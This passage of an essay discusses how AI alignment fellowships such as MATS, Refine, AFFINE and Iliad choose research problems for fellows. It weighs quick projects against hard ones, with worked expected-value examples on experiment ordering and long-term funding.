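Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute, makes the usual case for an easy start in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009). He plots problems by feasibility, roughly how long the project should take a given lab, and interest, meaning how much new knowledge he expects from it. A scientist can cross out any problem that is both less feasible and less interesting than another. Among the rest, Alon gives new graduate students the easy ones, because quick positive feedback builds confidence. Their second project can be more interesting. Postdocs have little time and need problems that are both feasible and interesting, while the head of a new lab can look for a grand challenge to spend ten years on.

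In Alon's scheme, the easy first problem does little harm because a second one follows. A doctoral student usually has the same supervisor for both, who remembers why the first was easy, but a fellow often does one project and then looks for a grant or a job. The whole sequence also takes ten years or more, which is too slow for anyone who expects very capable AI within five.

Alon wants students to take their time choosing a problem, even an easy one. New members of his lab are not allowed to commit to a problem for three months, which they spend reading, discussing and planning. That is as long as an entire fellowship, but it is about 5% of a five-year doctorate, while the one week that LASR Labs sets aside is 8% of its programme. The more important difference is that Alon's students look for problems themselves, while LASR's participants rank a list.

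Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, also thinks scientists choose too fast. He and his late mentor, Christopher Walsh, built a framework and a course for choosing problems, described in Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024). In their article in the journal Cell that year, they complain that scientists often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it.

The case for a hard first project is that a fellow learns the odds of success for herself. After three months on ELK she knows which ideas people have tried and why they failed, so she doesn't have to rely on rumour when she later chooses a problem. She may also find such problems less intimidating. The danger is the lack of feedback. She may leave the field with no paper and a low opinion of her own ability, even though the project showed her only that ELK is hard.

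A project can fall between the two. The toy version of the diamond vault gives a fellow experimental results within weeks and keeps the difficulty of ELK. Such projects are harder to design, and a mentor may not have one ready. A director could instead keep the quick project and reserve one day a week for a hard problem. That would take twelve of a fellow's sixty working days, and she would run about 16 experiments in sequence instead of 20.

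| First project | Case for it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | Many corrections in a short time | By the midway plan, the fellow's only idea for a next project is the same recipe on another model |
| Hard | First-hand knowledge of the odds | Two or three weeks pass and she has neither dropped an idea nor changed her mind about one |
| Toy version of a hard problem | Feedback, with the difficulty kept | The method would score just as well if it had missed the hard part |
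| Quick, plus a day a week on a hard problem | Cheap, and needs no new mentors | The weekly day disappears as the symposium approaches |

### When to make the problems harder

Neel Nanda's 2025 guide for people entering interpretability recommends projects of a few days, then sprints of one or two weeks, before anything longer. He groups research skills by how fast feedback arrives. A researcher finds out within minutes whether her code runs, but she may wait months to learn whether she picked a good problem. Nanda thinks beginners should start with the skills with fast feedback and not worry much about the slow ones yet.

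This is good teaching advice, but it also suggests how a habit could form. A fellow who spends twelve weeks on one assigned project might get twenty lessons in what makes an experiment work without learning what makes a question worth asking. Six two-week sprints would let her choose six problems, provided her mentor doesn't choose them for her. Even then, each sprint would mostly teach her whether the problem was feasible, so someone also has to discuss with her whether the answer mattered.

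A mentor can decide when to give a fellow harder problems by asking her to predict the result of each experiment before she runs it. If she thinks an outcome has a 50% chance, the result gives her one bit of information. At 80% she can expect 0.72 bits, and at 95% only 0.29. A fellow who is confident and nearly always right is learning little and should have a harder problem. If her predictions on the harder problem are no better than guessing for a month, the increase in difficulty was too large.

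A project can also get harder as it goes, depending on which part the fellow does first. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, advises starting with whatever will reduce uncertainty fastest rather than with the easiest part. Suppose a project needs a clean dataset, which takes two weeks to build and works out 95% of the time. It also needs the model to represent some hidden fact, which takes one week to check and has a 40% chance of being true. If she builds the dataset first, she expects to spend 2 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.95 weeks on the two steps. If she checks the hidden fact first, she expects to spend 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 weeks, because she usually finds out early that the project won't work.

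When every step must succeed and the steps can be done in any order, she should start with the one that has the highest value of (1 − *p*)/*T*, where *p* is its chance of success and *T* is the time it takes. Here that is 0.6 for the hidden fact and 0.025 for the dataset. Often she can't choose the order freely, because she needs some data before she can check anything. Twenty handwritten examples may be enough for a first look.

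A fellow who builds the dataset before testing the main idea has something presentable if the idea fails, and the easiest thing to do then is write up the dataset. If she does, she has turned a hard project into a quick one without deciding to. If a programme's final papers regularly drop the most uncertain part of the midway plan, its fellows are probably leaving that part too late.

### Teaching people to choose

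ASEE Prism's *We're Teaching Problem-Solving All Wrong* argues that in textbook-style problems, many decisions are already made for engineering students, including what the goal is and which concepts apply. Students therefore get little practice at these decisions, and people get good at them by making them and getting careful feedback. A mentor who hands out a well-chosen project makes much the same decisions for the student.

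Nanda suggests that before asking a mentor what he thinks of an idea, a fellow write down what she expects him to say, and then compare it with his answer. This gives her feedback on her judgment in minutes instead of months. But she is learning to predict one person's taste, and if the mentor has a streetlight habit, she will learn that too. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers who independently scored proposals agreed little more often than chance. A fellow would therefore do better to try the exercise with two mentors who disagree.

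Another option is for the fellow to write a page, before the first experiment, on which danger the project addresses, how a good result would reduce it, and what difficulty the simplified version leaves out. Wentworth's Carol could write a fluent page for any project, so a sympathetic reader isn't enough. Someone who doubts the whole research area should read the page and respond before there are results to defend. If a director collects 120 of these pages and nobody has changed or dropped a project, fellows are treating them as paperwork.

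Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, has trained people with puzzles in workshops, including one on the game Baba Is You. The exercise takes a day or two and may teach people to notice when they have assumed a difficulty away. But a puzzle is always solvable and somebody else chose it, so it gives no practice at judging how likely a problem is to be solvable or how important it is. It would be a reasonable sign of failure if fellows got better at puzzles but their research plans contained as many unexamined assumptions as before.

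In 2023, *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* asked the fellowship, now called MATS, to become more academic and add many more seminar hours. It argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science, because alignment has no settled framework for judging which questions are good and they usually can't afford the constant experiments that keep company researchers on track. Universities expect students to absorb these skills from an advisor over several years, but MATS had only months. In the last cohort's schedule, the letter found only one debate on research strategy and one seminar on technical writing that came close to teaching them.

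One reply called the letter "just wrong" in several ways. The commenter argued that software engineering trains people to think concretely and lets them run experiments so quickly that it is harder to stay wrong. The commenter also pointed out that MATS partly aims to place people in existing organisations, where somebody else sets the strategy.

In its reply to the letter, MATS said it already taught much of this. Its curriculum covered breadth, through literature reviews and noticing gaps; depth, through testable hypotheses and checkpoints; and originality, which MATS called epistemology in another account. To develop originality, fellows identify a threat and work backwards from it to something they can do now. They also ask how they would solve the problem with unlimited computing power. In an exercise called builder-breaker, one person proposes a solution and another looks for a case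 where it fails. MATS had run several strategy workshops in the winter of 2022–23 and planned more. The letter's writer was pleased and said this hadn't been visible from outside.

These exercises target the right skill, but nobody seems to have measured whether they change which problems fellows choose later. The letter also shows a risk in teaching strategy. Yann LeCun had predicted that in five years nobody would be using the type of language model common at the time. The letter called this not "that crazy" and used it to argue that newcomers paid such models too much attention. More than three years later, most fellows still study them. A fellow who followed that advice in 2023 would have changed direction because of a forecast her teacher took seriously.

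Research managers at MATS may help more than any seminar. They give fellows one-to-one help with strategy, and MATS keeps this separate from evaluation so that fellows can raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentor, such as a suspicion that their project doesn't matter.

### Programmes built for slower problems

In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company in London, ran an incubator called Refine to produce conceptual researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Adam Shimi, who ran it, judged in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants in the first cohort had met that aim. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found an opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

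Shimi blamed how he recruited participants, not the lack of quick results. He had advertised mostly to people already close to the field and got a rather uniform group. Every participant was weak in at least one trait he thought independent research requires, such as generating ideas or tolerating the strain. He also wished he had started with a survey of existing work and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

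All the Refine participants said the program was more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and they wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he notes that he also got negative feedback and that some participants already worked in alignment.

Refine's record is weak evidence about streetlighting. With no successes in five, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. "Radically different" is also a stricter test than "harder and more valuable", because someone who joined an existing attempt on ELK would fail the first but could pass the second. Shimi closed the programme partly because he had come to doubt its aim, which left the question of how to solve alignment to the next generation. He thought MATS was doing well at training conceptual researchers, but a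 participant in its 2021–22 pilot, commenting on Conjecture's post, recalled the pilot as more open-ended than the apprenticeships that followed.

AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory, tried again in 2026 with thirty participants and no required output. Its organisers think that grants and short programmes push newcomers with a talent for foundational work towards easier sub-problems. They told participants that nobody would judge their output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. In the end, it helped to tell them plainly to do ambitious theory and avoid anything empirical or likely to yield much in a month.

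The reaction matters for any director who plans to remove a deadline and wait for researchers' tastes to recover, because people who have spent years being graded will look for whatever they are now being graded on. AFFINE stated a different preference, which may have worked for the month, but someone who learns to avoid anything she could finish in a month also learns to ignore her odds of success. Such training could leave a habit of perseveration.

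On AFFINE's survey, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. The organisers say they can't measure the outcome they most wanted, freer thinking. Participants who work in governance or communication found the seminar much more useful than events in their own field. The figures come from one month after the seminar, so they don't show what anyone went on to work on.

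Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, began with a conference in August 2024. John Wentworth was among the announced speakers, and about 120 people came. The organisers published nine workshop papers from it more than eight months later, and called the delay silly. Iliad argued that academic journals were not a good place for long-term theory, and that most alignment work at machine-learning conferences leaned towards near-term questions that suit experiments, partly for good reasons. Its editors have since planned a journal. For the second set of papers, they offered about $200 for a useful review and asked reviewers to write an abstract telling other researchers what they would get from the paper.

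If a respected reviewer explains that a theorist has ruled out a family of approaches, a funder can see progress in what would otherwise look like a wasted year. Such reviews help people who already do this work, without requiring anyone to change their taste in problems. They could fail if reviewers praise whatever looks familiar to them.

Iliad's training has moved towards the usual format. According to *PIBBSS research residency 2026*, a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, another research organisation, was to end with a proposal, which Iliad would then help researchers submit to funders. A proposal suits a short programme because it rewards a good choice of problem, even if the researcher hasn't solved anything yet. Iliad then split the residency into a month of taught mathematics and a three-month fellowship, which should give people time for what Iliad calls "substantial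 research outputs".

Iliad selects mainly for mathematical ability, and its April 2026 course took 16 of 40 applicants. Selecting this way answers Wentworth's complaint about recruitment more directly than MATS's scoring rule does. But the fellowships now run for 11 to 14 weeks, and Iliad (2026) added three cohorts because it expects powerful AI soon. If short programmes produce the habit whatever the subject, Iliad's fellows are as likely to develop it as anyone else's. It is too early to see what they do next, but it would be a good sign if they kept working on the same kind of problem after a first proposal failed.

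MATS has grown instead. In May 2023 it responded to three worries about recruiting too many people into AI safety: that there wouldn't be enough jobs, that some recruits would end up speeding up AI development, and that newcomers with naive or overly deferential views would lower the standard of thinking. The third worry is the closest to the streetlight claim, because a deferential newcomer will work on whatever her mentor considers useful.

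MATS generally hasn't taken fellows without a mentor, because it thinks a mentor's accumulated knowledge helps produce strong, original researchers. AFFINE's organisers had participants teach one another instead, because they think good mentors are scarce and apprenticeship doesn't encourage the independence they want. Both could be right about different people. A fellow with no research experience probably gains more from a mentor's corrections than she loses in independence, whereas a mathematician with a doctorate may not.

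MATS also argued from timelines, saying that it was trying to let as many research directions proceed at once as is prudent, and that slower, more careful growth would make sense if powerful AI were further away. Ryan Kidd later observed in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the leading AI companies had since grown two- or threefold a year without seeming to worry about dilution. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company can see its models fall behind if it hires poorly, but a field might not find out that it hired people for the wrong problems until it is too late.

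Programmes advertise results they can count. Anthropic, for example, reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, so applicants can infer that the programme values publication. A director who wants fellows to take risks could also report how many fellows dropped a project for a good reason and how many, a year later, were working on something they had chosen themselves.

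### Funding after the programme

If grants rather than tastes hold people back, a director can do more with money than with a curriculum. The director could pay fellows a salary for several years without requiring any output, similar to the long grants associated with bolder work among biomedical scientists. Five years would cost $300,000 per person at the $5,000 a month that MATS pays its autumn 2026 fellows, before housing, computing or office space, or $150,000 at the $30,000 a year that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested. A programme could afford this for a few fellows in each cohort, but not for all.

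Such a grant also lets people continue when they should have stopped. The size of the loss depends on the odds, and the example from earlier sections gives a rough idea of it. In that example, solving the hard problem is worth 100 and a year of easy work is worth 3. The researcher's approach is equally likely to have a 10% chance of success each year or no chance at all. The table shows the expected value of five years, excluding any work she does after solving the problem.

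| What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Easy problems throughout | 15 |
| The hard problem, but the funder moves her to easy ones if she has no solution after two years | 17.6 |
| The hard problem for five years, with no check | 20.5 |
| The hard problem, with a check after two years that stops only hopeless approaches | 25 |

The loss from perseveration here is 4.5, the difference between the last two rows. Demanding a result after two years is 2.9 worse than letting her carry on unchecked, because it ends sound approaches along with hopeless ones. A check that caught every hopeless approach would be worth having as long as it wrongly stopped fewer than about 60% of the sound ones. If it caught only half of the hopeless ones, the limit would be about 30%.

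The grant should be long, and someone should review the researcher's reasoning rather than her output. At the start, she could list what she would expect to see if her approach were hopeless, and discuss the list every year with a sceptic who has no say over her funding. MATS already separates advice from evaluation in this way during the fellowship. The arrangement is failing if the list gets shorter each year while the approach stays the same.

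Alon describes a stage he calls the cloud, when experiments fail and nothing makes sense, and a new problem appears that nobody had planned to study. He advises moving to the new problem if it is more interesting and more feasible than the old one. This is often good advice, but a researcher who has been stuck for months will find almost any feasible problem attractive, and will probably find it interesting too. She can judge the new problem better by comparing it with what she wrote about the old one before she got stuck than by relying on how she feels while stuck.

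### A check before the next project

A researcher can examine her own next choice in an afternoon or so, without knowing whether she has the habit.

1. Write down the project you expect to choose and the hardest problem you would seriously consider instead. If no hard problem comes to mind, spend a day looking for one.
2. Estimate what solving each would be worth and your chance of solving the quick one. Subtract whatever other people or AI agents would probably do without you.
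3. Work out how likely you would have to be to solve the hard problem for the two to tie. If a year of quick work scores 3 and the hard problem is worth 100, the answer is 3%.
4. Ask someone who works on the hard problem what chance they would give you, and compare it with your own guess.
5. Imagine five years of guaranteed salary. If your choice changes, you may need a different grant more than a different attitude.
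6. Whichever you pick, write down what would make you stop, and a date to look at it again.

The fourth step is the most likely to change the decision. Suppose she guesses 2%, a theorist guesses 5%, and she has no reason to trust either guess more. The hard problem then scores 3.5 on average and the easy one 3, so she would choose the hard one. If she could find out which guess was right, she would choose the hard problem at 5% and the easy one at 2%, which would raise her expected score to 4. A week of reading and asking around would lower her expected score by about 0.07, so it is worthwhile even if it has only a one-in-seven chance of settling the question.
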